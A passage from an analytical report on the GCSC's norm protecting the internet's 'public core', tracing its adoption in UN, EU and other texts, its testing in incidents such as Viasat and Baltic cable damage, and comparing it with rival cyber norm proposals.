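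The most direct remedy would have been to add a few words to the norm itself, stating that it gives no government authority over the management of the core. The commission explained its views on the multistakeholder model at length in its final report, but people who quoted the norm omitted that explanation. If the reservation had been part of the norm, it would at least have been obvious when someone quoted the norm selectively.

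Such a clause could not have stopped Russia from borrowing the phrase or changed Russia's policy, which was much older than the norm. It might have made the UN negotiations harder, because Russia and China would have had to accept the multistakeholder model to get a rule about attacks. The OEWG avoided that argument partly by treating internet governance as a matter for other UN bodies.

### The language since 2021

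The Declaration for the Future of the Internet of April 2022 used the GGE's term "technical infrastructure" instead of "public core". But the governments that endorsed it also promised to refrain from undermining that infrastructure, which made restraint a separate commitment again, as it had not been in the UN reports.

Taken literally, the Declaration is stricter than the GCSC's norm because it has no threshold clause, so any undermining would violate it. It also puts the duty of restraint beside a commitment to protect the multistakeholder system of internet governance. Governments could write this because those most opposed to it were not involved, and neither Russia nor China has signed.

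A second OEWG worked from 2021 to 2025 and agreed on three annual reports and a final one. In the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* of July 2025, states recall that they have agreed to be guided by the earlier OEWG and GGE reports. Both versions of the 2021 wording therefore still stand, at least by reference.

States also agreed that the second OEWG's reports would be the basis for talks in a permanent body, now called the Global Mechanism, which is the subject of UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026). The Mechanism starts with "the general availability or integrity of the Internet" as agreed language and "public core" as a Dutch proposal in an old annex.

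The dispute over who should run the internet is handled in another UN process, the World Summit on the Information Society, which produced the Tunis Agenda. The General Assembly completed a twenty-year review of that process in December 2025. Member states reaffirmed that governments, companies, civil society and the technical community should all take part in governing the internet, and they made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. On who should govern the internet, they stayed closer to the GCSC's position than to Russia's.

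A government that wanted to restore "public core" in the security talks would need consensus. States agreed in 2021 that any permanent forum should be "consensus driven", so China, which had asked the OEWG in 2020 to leave the term out, could still block it.

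## Whether states have kept to the norm

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nine months after the UN's experts agreed on protecting the internet's technical infrastructure. Hackers on both sides attacked networks and name servers, Ukraine asked for Russia's removal from the domain name system, and from 2023 ships repeatedly damaged cables on the Baltic seabed. Judging a government's conduct is harder than checking whether it has signed a declaration, because one has to establish who acted and whether the damage was intentional and substantial, as the threshold clause requires.

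| Incident | Who was responsible | Threshold met? | Did a government invoke the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting of Crimea and Kherson | Russia, as occupier | Arguable | None known |
| Flood attacks in the war, from February 2022 | Both sides, mostly unproven | Probably not | None known |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Russia, according to the EU, US and UK | Depends on "intentionally" | Only UN norms in general |
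| Request to disconnect Russia, February 2022 | Ukraine, openly | No damage, because the request failed | None known |
| Twitter route leak, March 2022 | A Russian operator | No | None known |
| Fitburg cable damage, December 2025 | Two crew members, according to a Finnish court | Intentional, probably not substantial | None known |

### Routes and name servers in Ukraine

Broeders and Sukumar write that Russia has continually used route hijacks to send traffic meant for occupied territories, such as Crimea and Kherson, through its own networks. These hijacks are easier to attribute than most because the Russian army controlled the ground. The rerouting was deliberate and affected everyone who lived there, but it is less clear that it damaged the "integrity" of the routing system. If a provider under occupation does get its connection from a Russian network, the route announcements are accurate,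 even though the occupation that led to them is wrong.

Evidence of routing attacks on the rest of Ukraine is thin. Luconi and Vecchio (2022), in *Impact of the First Months of War on Routing and Latency*, found a substantial increase in route announcements and withdrawals, but either physical damage or cyber attacks could have caused it. Stagni (2022), speaking for RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, told Italian network operators that it was unclear whether such attacks had been widespread and that some might have gone unreported.

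One routing incident did reach the wider internet, when a Russian operator announced a route to some of Twitter's addresses on 28 March 2022. According to *Two Months of War* (Kolkman, 2022), people who examined the incident suspected that the operator had meant only to block Twitter at home and had leaked the route by mistake, as Pakistan Telecom had done with YouTube in 2008. The 2022 leak caused much less trouble because many networks now compare announcements with signed records of who may announce which addresses, and reject those that do not match. If the suspicion is right, the leak was not intentional damage. But Kolkman had told the IGF session of December 2021 that malice behind a routing error is "not always easy to prove", so an attacker could pass off a hijack as a mistake.

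Flood attacks like the one on Dyn were far more common. According to *Internet impacts due to the war in Ukraine* (Madory, 2022), they began on 15 February, nine days before the invasion, and the first targets included the company that hosted the Ukrainian army's website. Broeders and Sukumar describe an exponential increase in attacks on DNS services and say that both Russian and Ukrainian actors flooded networks. These attacks were deliberate, but most seem to have targeted particular organisations, so they would not meet the "substantially" condition.

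The words "knowingly allow" are a bigger problem for both governments. Ukraine publicly recruited volunteers for an "IT Army" two days after Russia invaded, so it could hardly claim not to know what they were doing. It would have to argue that their attacks on Russian targets did not damage the general availability or integrity of the public core.

Russia also set up its own certificate authority to keep Russian websites working when sanctions cut them off from foreign certificate authorities. Broeders and Sukumar report that many observers suspect the state will use it to intercept traffic. This suspicion does not show that Russia has breached the norm, though a government that forged certificates for its whole population would come close to doing so.

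### The Viasat attack

Governments attributed the attack on Viasat more firmly than any other incident of the war discussed here. About an hour before the invasion, attackers disabled part of KA-SAT, a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. Researchers found a program that had wiped routers and modems, and 5,800 wind turbines in Germany became unreachable, according to Security Affairs' *Cyber warfare*. The EU, the United States and Britain blamed Russia that May. The EU's foreign policy chief said the EU had never before formally blamed the Russian authorities for cyber attacks, according to Arab News' *West blames Russia for satellite hack ahead of Ukraine invasion*.

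The GCSC included satellite links in the public core only in its longer list of 2019. The damage spread across several countries, but Russia may not have intended that. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that the attack was meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control and had "spillover impacts" elsewhere. By his account, the harm to other Europeans was a side effect. This raises the same doubt as the attack on Dyn, because "intentionally" may cover only the damage the attacker wanted.

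European governments did appeal to norms. The EU and its members, joined by Norway, called Russia's cyberattacks against Ukraine contrary to "the expectations set by all UN Member States, including the Russian Federation" in a declaration published by Utenriksdepartementet as *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022). The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine* cited both international law and the norms of responsible state behaviour. The EU declaration mentions critical infrastructure but not the public core or the internet's general availability.

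The EU could write "including the Russian Federation" only because Russia had joined the UN consensus. Russia never signed the Paris Call, so nobody could have held it to that text. The weaker UN text was therefore more useful here, although the EU relied on the UN norms as a whole and not on the clause about the internet.

### Ukraine's request and two refusals

On 28 February 2022 Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, ".ru", ".рф" and ".su". He also asked it to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg and to help revoke the certificates of websites under those domains. He argued that Russian websites were spreading the propaganda that made atrocities possible, and that users would look for reliable information elsewhere. He separately asked RIPE NCC to withdraw its Russian members' internet addresses.

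ICANN refused Ukraine's request within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority" (Domain Incite, *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*). Olive (2022), in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, explained to ICANN's community that ICANN's role in country domains is mostly to validate requests from within the country.

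RIPE NCC (2022) refused on 10 March. It had no mandate to withdraw addresses and believed nobody should use the registry "to enforce political outcomes". It also doubted that the measure would work. Network operators decide for themselves how to route traffic, so deleting Russian entries would probably have had little immediate effect on Russian traffic and made it harder for operators everywhere to see where traffic came from.

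If ICANN had complied, the damage would have been deliberate and very large. Broeders and Sukumar add that cutting off Russia would have hurt Central Asian countries that depend on it for routing. Yet the request might have been lawful. Broeders and Sukumar think a state injured by an internationally wrongful act may respond by cutting the violator off from exchange points or DNS servers, if the measure is temporary and proportionate. Such a countermeasure could be lawful and still violate the norm, which since 2019 has had no reservation for existing rights.

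ICANN and RIPE NCC would very probably have refused even if the GCSC had never met. The two refusals are what the norm's supporters would have wanted, but both organizations relied on their own mandates and on the neutrality of their work, principles much older than the norm. RIPE NCC quoted a principle of the root server operators' advisory committee, that the system must be a stable platform for "all users".

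### Cables in the Baltic and elsewhere

The Baltic has had several cable and pipeline outages since 2022. In October 2023 Finland began investigating suspected sabotage of a cable to Estonia, and within days Sweden reported damage to another cable nearby. Sources in Helsinki initially blamed Russian actors, according to Broeders and Sukumar. Finnish police then traced the damage to the anchor of a Hong Kong-flagged ship, and Chinese investigators later called it an accident.

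On Christmas Day 2024 the tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor across a power cable and four telecommunications cables. The Helsinki District Court dismissed the case against three of the ship's officers in October 2025. It held that it had no jurisdiction because the damage had occurred outside Finnish waters and prosecutors had not proved intent.

The next prosecution led to convictions. On 31 December 2025 the cargo ship Fitburg, sailing from St Petersburg to Israel, damaged two telecommunications cables in the Gulf of Finland. On 5 November 2026 the same court sentenced its Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and an Azerbaijani crew member to two years and ten months, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026). The court found that they had acted intentionally, because the ship had dragged an anchor chain and shank along the seabed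 for about 130 kilometres. Both men deny wrongdoing, and the captain will appeal.

*Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista* (Perälä, 2026) reports that the Fitburg's anchor crossed nine telecommunications and power cables and a gas pipe. The court found that the anchor had gone down in Russian waters. It claimed jurisdiction this time because the crimes were intentional and their consequences occurred in Finland.

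The verdict shows that a court can establish intent in a case like this, so the word "intentionally" does not make the norm impossible to apply. "Substantially" is the harder condition to meet, because losing two cables does not make the internet generally unavailable in Finland or Estonia, which have others. The case also shows little about what any state did. gCaptain reports no finding that a government was involved, and the position of the anchor is not evidence that Russian officials knowingly allowed it. Authorities in the region have nonetheless blamed Russia for the series of incidents, according to Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026). Western officials have also said that the Russian military tried in 2026 to test technology for disabling undersea cables, but preparing such an attack does not violate the norm, which covers only damage.

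Two cases outside Europe show how much the threshold depends on geography. In February 2023 Taiwan's Matsu islands lost both their cables and had very little internet for about seven weeks. Taiwan's telecom company blamed two Chinese vessels, but nobody proved intent. The loss was general for the islanders, though hardly anyone else noticed. In early 2024 three cables in the Red Sea failed, probably because a cargo ship hit by a Houthi missile dragged its anchor as it drifted. The damage affected traffic between Europe and Asia, but the attackers had aimed at the ship.

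### Signs of restraint

Governments did hold back in one respect. The G7 countries exempted internet access from their 2022 sanctions on Russia, and companies could continue to provide internet infrastructure there, Kolkman writes. The EU added a similar exemption to its sanctions on 3 June.

Some of the damage had happened by then. Between 28 February and 15 March, exchange points disconnected at least eight Russian networks, by Kolkman's count. Traffic had fewer direct routes, which made it slower and more expensive to carry. Broeders and Sukumar report that some exchange points were following EU and British sanctions, while others were weighing their business interests against their moral responsibility. The disconnections did not cut Russia off, but they show how sanctions can harm the core without any hacking.

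The exemptions are consistent with the norm. The Internet Society, which had helped pay for the GCSC, lobbied for sanctions to spare internet infrastructure, but governments also had other reasons to keep Russians online, such as preserving their access to foreign news. Broeders and Sukumar call the exemptions "political choices for restraint" but do not claim that the norm produced them. They warn that such choices are easier to reverse than legal limits.

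They also mention, in a note, research suggesting that Russia now keeps its data-wiping programs from spreading across borders. This would be a real change from 2017, when NotPetya, malware that Russia released in Ukraine, spread around the world. The norm could be one reason, but an attacker would also make this change to avoid drawing NATO members into a war or damaging companies in its own country.

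The absence of a global outage since 2017 is weaker evidence still. Nobody had caused one before 2017 either, when there was no norm. Redundancy and self-interest would keep the internet working even if nobody cared about the norm. The internet is built to survive the loss of parts. In 2013, a flood attack connected with the anti-spam group Spamhaus hit four major exchange points and slowed traffic, but networks sent data around the affected servers. Ukraine's internet held up partly because the country has unusually many exchange points and many links to foreign networks. And a government that brought down the routing system or the DNS root would also hurt its own banks, companies and spies.

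### What international law forbids

If the norm does not bind states, existing international law might still forbid the same attacks. Broeders and Sukumar conclude that it does so only in some cases, because it applies mainly to an operation's effects inside another state's territory.

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force. A cyber operation can count as force if its scale and physical effects are serious enough. An attack on the DNS that shut down hospitals or transport systems and killed people would arguably qualify, but none of the incidents since 2022 has had such effects through the DNS.

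The rule against intervention covers less violent acts but has two conditions. The operation must concern something each state may decide freely, such as its elections, and it must be coercive. The first condition is awkward for defenders of the public core, who have argued for years that no government owns it. Many governments agree. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, several important states rejected or expressed reservations about treaty language that would have recognised a state right to control international routing. The United States later gave up its oversight of the naming and numbering functions. But if the core is not any state's internal affair, an attack on it does not obviously meet the first condition.

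An attack that uses the core to reach something else is easier to classify. In one of Broeders and Sukumar's examples, a state hijacks the routes to another country's online voting system while citizens abroad are voting. This would arguably be coercive intervention because it interferes with an election, not because it hijacks routes.

The law of state responsibility is in one way stricter than the norm, since a state does not escape responsibility merely by showing that it meant no harm. But a state is responsible only if it has breached an obligation, and Broeders and Sukumar find it difficult to say that states owe one another a general duty to protect the public core.

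In wartime, the law of armed conflict also requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether this law can protect a protocol such as BGP as an "object" or only the civilian systems that rely on it. Civilian cables and routers can become military targets because armed forces also use them. Broeders and Sukumar want states to declare how they think these rules apply to the public core.

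### Why "knowingly allow" meets resistance

The idea behind "knowingly allow" dates back at least to the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

Governments disagree about whether this amounts to a legal duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Several accept such a duty. The United States, Britain and New Zealand contest it, while Australia and Canada prefer to decide case by case, according to Broeders and Sukumar. These five countries share intelligence and would be essential to any global effort to detect attacks. Their caution is understandable because much malicious traffic passes through American and British networks, and a legal duty could make those governments answerable for failing to stop it. Even under the GCSC's wording, they could no longer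 plead ignorance once somebody had notified them of an attack.

Supporters of the norm also raise an objection. Lawyers usually derive due diligence from sovereignty, reasoning that because a state controls what is on its territory, it must prevent harm from there. A government could use that duty to justify tighter control over cables, exchange points and registries. Broeders and Sukumar see this risk, and that reasoning is close to the argument Russia made in 2021.

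### A political value that governments have hardly used

Broeders and Sukumar judge the norm's value to be political, not legal, because states' practice has not yet matched their declarations. For the norm to become customary law, states would have to follow it consistently, object when others do not, and perhaps sign agreements to protect the core together. So far they have mostly not signed such agreements, and their objections have been about other things, such as critical infrastructure or aggression.

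They describe the political value of an explicit norm as giving others "the language to condemn" a violation. That seems right in principle, since a norm can survive violations if other states treat them as violations, and silence would weaken this one. But the Viasat attack gave European governments a good occasion to use that language, and they used more general language instead. Even Kolkman, a former GCSC commissioner, did not mention the norm in his review of the war's effects on what he called the internet's core.

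### Who watches, and what would count as evidence

No official body monitors compliance with the norm, but several organisations collect relevant technical measurements. The Internet Society publishes data on outages and blocking from organisations such as OONI, which tests for censorship, and M-Lab, which measures connection speeds. RIPE NCC records route announcements, and companies such as Kentik and Cloudflare see a large share of traffic. These sources can often show within hours that a route changed or a network became unreachable, but they usually cannot show who ordered it or why, both of which matter under the norm.

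Police and intelligence agencies can sometimes fill that gap, but police act only where they have jurisdiction, and intelligence agencies publish what suits their governments. The Fitburg investigation and trial took ten months, even though Finland had custody of the ship and suspects. A state that altered name server records from abroad would leave investigators much less evidence. Nobody has turned the plans of the Paris Call's working groups into regular public assessments of states.

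Better evidence that the norm has an effect would come from inside governments. An archive or a court case might show that officials abandoned an attack on routing because of the norm, or narrowed it to stay below the threshold. Military instructions that put root servers or certificate authorities off limits would also count, especially if a government adopted them after endorsing the norm and kept to them when an attack would have been useful.

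Outsiders could also learn from a state's excuses whether it accepts a norm. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within it. Russia answered the Viasat accusation by denying involvement. If it had argued instead that the damage was not "substantial", it would have accepted the norm as the standard.

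The internal reviews of cyber operations that the GGE recommended in 2021 could produce evidence sooner. A government could publish its review criteria without revealing any operation. If the criteria covered routing and name servers, researchers could at least compare the government's later conduct with its own stated limit.

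## Why this norm was taken up and other proposals were not

The public core norm gained more formal recognition than most of its many rivals, whatever its effect on states' conduct. In June 2019 the GCSC was comparing about 150 draft norms from various organisations, according to Digital Watch's session report, *Global commission on stability of the cyberspace, towards a cyber stability framework* (2019). At that session Lynn St Amour, who chaired the IGF's advisory group, said that norms tend to proliferate and that most have no means of enforcement or monitoring.

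The commission's seven other norms make the best comparison, because the same people drafted them with the same funding and access to governments. If those advantages were enough to get a norm taken up, states should have taken up all eight about equally.

### The commission's other norms

The norm on election infrastructure came out in May 2018, six months after the public core norm. It protects voting machines, electoral rolls and similar systems from disruption, but it does not cover attempts to sway voters. *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core* describes Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election as a trolling campaign on social media and two operations to steal and leak emails. None of these disrupted voting systems, so the norm would not have forbidden them. The Paris Call uses the broader term "electoral processes", but its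 supporters promise only to strengthen their capacity to prevent foreign interference.

The Netherlands proposed the election norm at the UN alongside the public core norm, both as guidance on norm 13(f). Pakistan, Ecuador and Germany backed similar wording, and the OEWG's pre-draft included a request that states not disrupt infrastructure essential to "political processes". The zero draft of January 2021 omitted the norm, and it never returned. Electoral processes stayed in the OEWG's chapter on threats, and the GGE later listed them among its examples of critical infrastructure. In 2022 a version of the norm did reach the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, whose signatories promised not to use the internet to undermine electoral infrastructure.

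The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace published the remaining six norms in *Norm Package Singapore* (November 2018). Under one of them, nobody should tamper with products during development or production if this "may substantially impair the stability of cyberspace". The commission's explanatory note allows states to intercept and alter a limited number of devices for espionage or criminal investigations. The Paris Call replaced this prohibition with a technical goal to "strengthen the security" of products and their supply chains, which doesn't require supporters to refrain from anything.

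Under the norm on botnets, nobody should hijack the general public's devices to carry out attacks. It has no threshold, and the commission's note rules out mass hijacking "irrespective of motivation", though police may plant software on a particular suspect's device. The Paris Call does not mention botnets, and there is no sign that any government took up the norm. State hackers continued the practice. In early 2024 American authorities announced that they had disrupted two networks of hijacked routers, one used by Chinese state hackers and the other by Russian military intelligence.

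Governments also discover software flaws, which they can report to the manufacturer or keep secret and exploit. Under the commission's norm on disclosure, each state should have a transparent procedure for deciding between the two, with a presumption in favour of reporting. The United States had published such a procedure a year earlier. The Geneva Internet Platform's *Geneva Digital Watch newsletter* (2017) reported that the United States disclosed over 90 percent of the flaws it found, and quoted Edward Snowden's reply that keeping ten serious flaws secret outweighs disclosing ninety minor ones. The Paris Call encourages responsible disclosure in general but does not address the flaws that governments keep secret. The GGE came closer in 2021 when it suggested that states consider adopting policies to guide such decisions, but it left out the presumption in favour of reporting.

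Two other norms call for action instead of restraint. Developers should take reasonable steps to avoid and fix significant vulnerabilities, and states should pass laws to ensure "basic cyber hygiene". Both ideas are now in EU law. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for manufacturers of digital products, although most of them do not apply until December 2027, and the NIS2 Directive requires organisations in important sectors to have basic cyber hygiene practices. These two norms are better reflected in legal duties than the public core norm is, but the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace deserves little credit for that. In its note on hygiene, the commission acknowledged that standards already existed and were gaining acceptance. Regulators also had their own reasons for wanting safer products.

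Under the last norm, non-state actors should not conduct offensive cyber operations, and states should stop them. The Paris Call narrows this to hacking back "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors", so a government can still hire a contractor for its own operations. The commission's note allows this too, because it treats anyone acting on a state's behalf as part of the state. The note also uses a similar phrase, "for their own purposes or those of third parties", so the two passages may be related.

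### Two proposals from outside the commission

In March 2017 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposed a norm to protect financial data. In *Toward A Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017) wanted G20 leaders to declare that no state may conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally manipulates the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms". States would also have to respond promptly to other states' requests for help in stopping such activity.

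They reasoned that an attack on an electricity grid mostly hurts one country and its neighbours, whereas false records at a bank could cause a bankruptcy that spreads through the world's financial system. Like the GCSC, they left out confidentiality. They also left out availability, because corrupted records are harder to repair than an interrupted service. Unlike the GCSC, they set no threshold of severity. Their norm would also apply in wartime.

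The Carnegie Endowment's *Protecting Financial Stability* traces the idea to a 2010 book by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, who wanted a treaty against altering banks' data, and to a 2014 Estonian paper to the GGE. Estonia singled out the financial system as a shared interest of all states, but asked them to reduce the damage from attacks and did not propose a prohibition.

The G20's finance ministers had already warned on 18 March 2017 that malicious use of ICT could endanger financial stability. Maurer and colleagues hoped that the G20's heads of state would adopt the norm that July, but the leaders did not. In *International Strategy to Better Protect the Financial System Against Cyber Threats* (2020), Maurer and Nelson were still asking finance ministers for a declaration of restraint, and UN members for an explicit statement that banks are critical infrastructure. Both UN reports of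 2021 do give financial services as an example of such infrastructure.

Carnegie's rule also had some weaker support. T20 Italy (2021), a group of think tanks advising the G20, observed that the G7, the G20 and some governments had emphasised norms to protect finance, especially against attacks on data integrity. Australia, the Netherlands and Britain had stated that cyber attacks from abroad may be illegal, which *The Global Cyber Threat to Financial Systems* (Maurer and Nelson, 2021) counted as "initial steps". Australia had told the OEWG that intervening in the stability of another state's financial system would breach international law, but this legal claim concerned serious cases and did not amount to accepting Carnegie's rule.

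A more ambitious proposal came from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. On 14 February 2017, four days before the GCSC's launch, he called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", a treaty to protect civilians from state cyber attacks in peacetime. States would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, to report software flaws to manufacturers, and to limit the development and spread of cyber weapons. Smith was still campaigning for the treaty in Geneva that November. The Geneva Internet Platform reports that speakers there welcomed his call to governments and discussed how companies and civil society might help draft a treaty.

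Governments never opened negotiations on the Digital Geneva Convention that Microsoft's Brad Smith proposed. Only the part of his plan that companies could carry out themselves succeeded. In April 2018, 34 firms signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses. UN members later negotiated a cyber treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, but it covers crime and police cooperation, not attacks by states.

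| Proposal | Central wording | Government sponsor | Highest degree of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public core (GCSC, 2017) | Nobody should "intentionally and substantially" damage it | Netherlands | UN consensus text, reworded; the name is in EU law |
| Election infrastructure (GCSC, 2018) | No operations "intended to disrupt" the technical infrastructure of elections | Netherlands | UN consensus text, as an example; restraint in a 2022 declaration |
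| Tampering (GCSC, 2018) | No tampering that "may substantially impair" stability | None known | Declaration, as a call for safer products |
| Botnets (GCSC, 2018) | Do not "commandeer the general public's ICT resources" | None known | None found |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities (GCSC, 2018) | Transparent procedures, with a presumption "in favor of disclosure" | None known | UN consensus text, as a suggestion without the presumption |
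| Reducing vulnerabilities (GCSC, 2018) | Developers should take "reasonable steps" | None known | EU law, probably independently |
| Cyber hygiene (GCSC, 2018) | States should "ensure basic cyber hygiene" | None known | EU law, probably independently |
| Offensive operations by non-state actors (GCSC, 2018) | Non-state actors "should not engage" in them | France, for hacking back | Declaration, narrowed to hacking back |
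| Financial data (Carnegie, 2017) | No manipulation of the "integrity" of banks' data and algorithms | None known; Estonia had raised the subject | UN consensus text, only as an example of critical infrastructure |
| Digital Geneva Convention (Microsoft, 2017) | A treaty limiting state attacks in peacetime | None known | None; companies signed a separate accord |

The public core norm stands out less in this table than its supporters' accounts suggest. Election systems and banks also became examples of critical infrastructure in UN texts, and EU law imposes more on manufacturers than on anyone who might damage the public core. The norm is unusual because governments and legislators copied its wording in three separate settings, and an explanation of its uptake has to account for that.

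### What the theory predicts

Political scientists call people who try to establish a new norm "norm entrepreneurs". In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe how these entrepreneurs first persuade some governments, usually with help from an organisation that gives them a platform. Once enough governments have joined, others follow quickly, partly because they do not want to be left out. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a "cascade" and say that it rarely starts before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Their example is the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which about 60 states supported in May 1997 and some 120 signed that December.

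The Paris Call passed that mark in 2019, with 67 states, but had gained only 14 more by 2021. Finnemore and Sikkink also say that some states matter more than others because they are critical to the norm's purpose. None of the three largest cyber powers had joined the Call until the United States signed. The theory can therefore explain the stall, but it could also have explained continued growth, so it is of limited help in explaining why states took up some proposals and not others.

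Finnemore and Duncan Hollis adapted the theory to cybersecurity in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016). They stress that promoters can attach a new norm to an accepted one and that the choice of forum affects the result. Like Finnemore, Hollis had links to the commission, whose final report thanks him for work that informed its deliberations. But he also moderated the launch of Carnegie's proposal, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), so good advice about norms cannot explain why the commission's norm was taken up and Carnegie's proposal was not.

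### A phrase to copy

The public core norm is not especially short, though a shorter text is easier to copy. Its final version has 34 words, compared with 20 for the norm on botnets and 14 for the one on hygiene. The "Digital Geneva Convention" probably had the most memorable name of all the proposals, but no government started negotiations in response to it.

It probably helped more that drafters could separate what the norm protects from what it prohibits. Nearly everyone wants "the general availability or integrity of the public core", so the French could write "prevent activity" before the wording about damage, and the EU could write "sustaining" before the phrase itself. The botnet norm cannot be adapted this way because it contains little besides its prohibition. The separation also let governments adopt the phrase and leave out the prohibition.

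The election norm also contains a phrase that can be used on its own, and the GGE seems to have reused it for the internet. At the UN, the name "public core" hindered the norm, which made more progress without it. So the name "public core" helps explain the form that adoption took in Paris and Brussels, but not why governments wanted the norm.

### A link to an agreed norm

Several governments had told the UN that they did not want new norms, so a proposal had a better chance as an interpretation of an existing one. Wolfgang Kleinwächter of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace wrote in 2019 that all eight of the commission's norms build on the 11 norms from 2015, and that the public core norm makes the one on critical infrastructure more specific.

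A link to earlier agreements does not by itself explain why states took up this norm and not the others, because nearly every proposal in the table had one. The norm on tampering expands on the 2015 norm about supply chains, and the norm on disclosure expands on the 2015 norm about reporting vulnerabilities. Carnegie presented its rule as a first step in applying what the GGE and the G20 had already accepted. The clearest exception is Microsoft's treaty, which would have required governments to start again. Microsoft proposed it a few months before the GGE collapsed over international law. A link may well be necessary at the UN, but many proposals that had one were not taken up.

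The election norm is the hardest case for this explanation. It came from the same commission as the public core norm, and the same government submitted both in one paper, as guidance on the same 2015 norm. Yet only the public core, under another name, stayed in the OEWG's chapter on norms.

The published comments do not show who had the election norm removed, but they suggest two reasons. First, a norm on "political processes" could have reopened an older dispute about what people may say online. China wanted states to refrain from using ICT to undermine one another's "political, economic and social stability", and Zimbabwe complained of hostile propaganda on social media. Western governments have long feared that such language would justify censorship. Second, several Western governments had already declared that manipulating another country's election results breaks international law. They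 had less to gain from a voluntary norm, which might even have suggested that the law was unclear.

### Room for existing practice

The public core norm requires little of most states because it forbids only damage that is intentional and substantial. According to *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core*, the commission set this limit to account for the many states that let their armed forces and intelligence agencies use the internet's key protocols for operations. No state took up the botnet norm, which would have banned a current practice without exception. Both cases fit the explanation that states take up norms that require little of them.

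Other cases fit this explanation less well. The norm on tampering has a threshold and an express exemption for targeted espionage, but governments adopted only the milder request for safer products. The election norm did not cover the leaks and trolling of 2016. Carnegie argued that its rule would only make explicit what states already did. Maurer and colleagues pointed out that the United States had reportedly refrained from attacking Saddam Hussein's financial systems, that a 2011 Russian draft convention called for protecting the flow of financial information, and that China had an interest in a stable system because the renminbi had become an IMF reserve currency.

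A government can refrain from something for years without wanting to promise never to do it. Under American doctrine, targets that sustain an enemy's war effort can be legitimate, and banks may be among them. A Carnegie paper suggested that Washington could keep the doctrine and still put banks' data off limits, but this would have meant giving up an option in wartime. The public core norm's threshold clause lets a government keep such options. This does not show that the clause caused the norm's success. Governments also accepted EU legislation and the 2022 declaration, which left the clause out, and none has said publicly that it supported the norm because of the clause.

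Clarke's consulting firm said in 2013 that arms control often starts with nations promising not to do what they never intended to do. If the public core norm succeeded this way, its wide acceptance is poor evidence that it restrains anyone. But such promises can matter later, if a government with different intentions comes to power.

### Sponsors, office-holders and timing

Government sponsorship explains the UN results better than any feature of the text. The Netherlands tabled two of the commission's eight norms, and the OEWG's early drafts contained versions of both. The other six had no known sponsor there, and none had its own clause in the drafts' list of proposed norms. Sponsorship seems to have secured a hearing, but it was not enough to secure agreement, as the fate of the election norm shows.

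Carnegie took its proposal to finance ministries, which deal with the resilience of banks, but foreign ministries negotiate norms for states. Maurer and Nelson found that the G7's expert group on financial cyber security and its diplomatic group on cyber norms had not met with each other once since they were created in 2016. The Dutch foreign ministry, by contrast, had made the public core part of its own strategy and sent its diplomats to the UN.

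Public office held by a GCSC member mattered only in the European Union. Marietje Schaake was a member of the European Parliament when she proposed amendments on the public core, and without her the words would probably not have entered the Cybersecurity Act. She had no such role in Paris or New York. Former office seems to count for less. Michael Chertoff, the GCSC's co-chair and a former US secretary of homeland security, gave the opening remarks at the launch of Carnegie's proposal, but the G20 did not adopt it.

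Timing is a simpler explanation, and it accounts for part of the pattern in Europe. The commission published the public core norm a year before the Paris Call and early in the negotiations on the Cybersecurity Act. The Singapore norms came out in the same month as the Paris Call, only weeks before EU negotiators settled the Act's final text, so even an enthusiastic legislator would have struggled to add them. But by the time the OEWG asked for comments in 2020, all eight norms had been public for more than a year, so the head start cannot explain why the Netherlands chose only two. It chose the two oldest, perhaps because they had had longer to become Dutch policy.

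The comparison is limited because it covers only ten proposals, most of them from one commission, while about 140 others were in circulation. At most, it suggests that three factors together explain why the norm was taken up. A committed government backed it from the start, it came out early enough for Paris and Brussels to use, and others could adapt its wording without giving up much.

### The sceptical account

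If a government sponsor mattered that much, the commission may have mattered very little. On this view, the public core norm was a Dutch proposal that a friendly commission made look independent.

The chronology supports the sceptics. A Dutch government advisory body published the idea in 2015, the foreign ministry hosted the workshop that supplied part of the wording in 2016, and the Netherlands proposed a norm to the GGE before the commission had published one. Bill Woodcock said that he and his colleagues had moved the effort from the UN to the commission. The final report says the commission was launched under the "patronage" of the Dutch foreign minister. Joseph Nye, a commissioner, wrote in *Eight norms for stability in cyberspace* (The Strategist, 2019) that the commission was "originally convened by the Dutch government".

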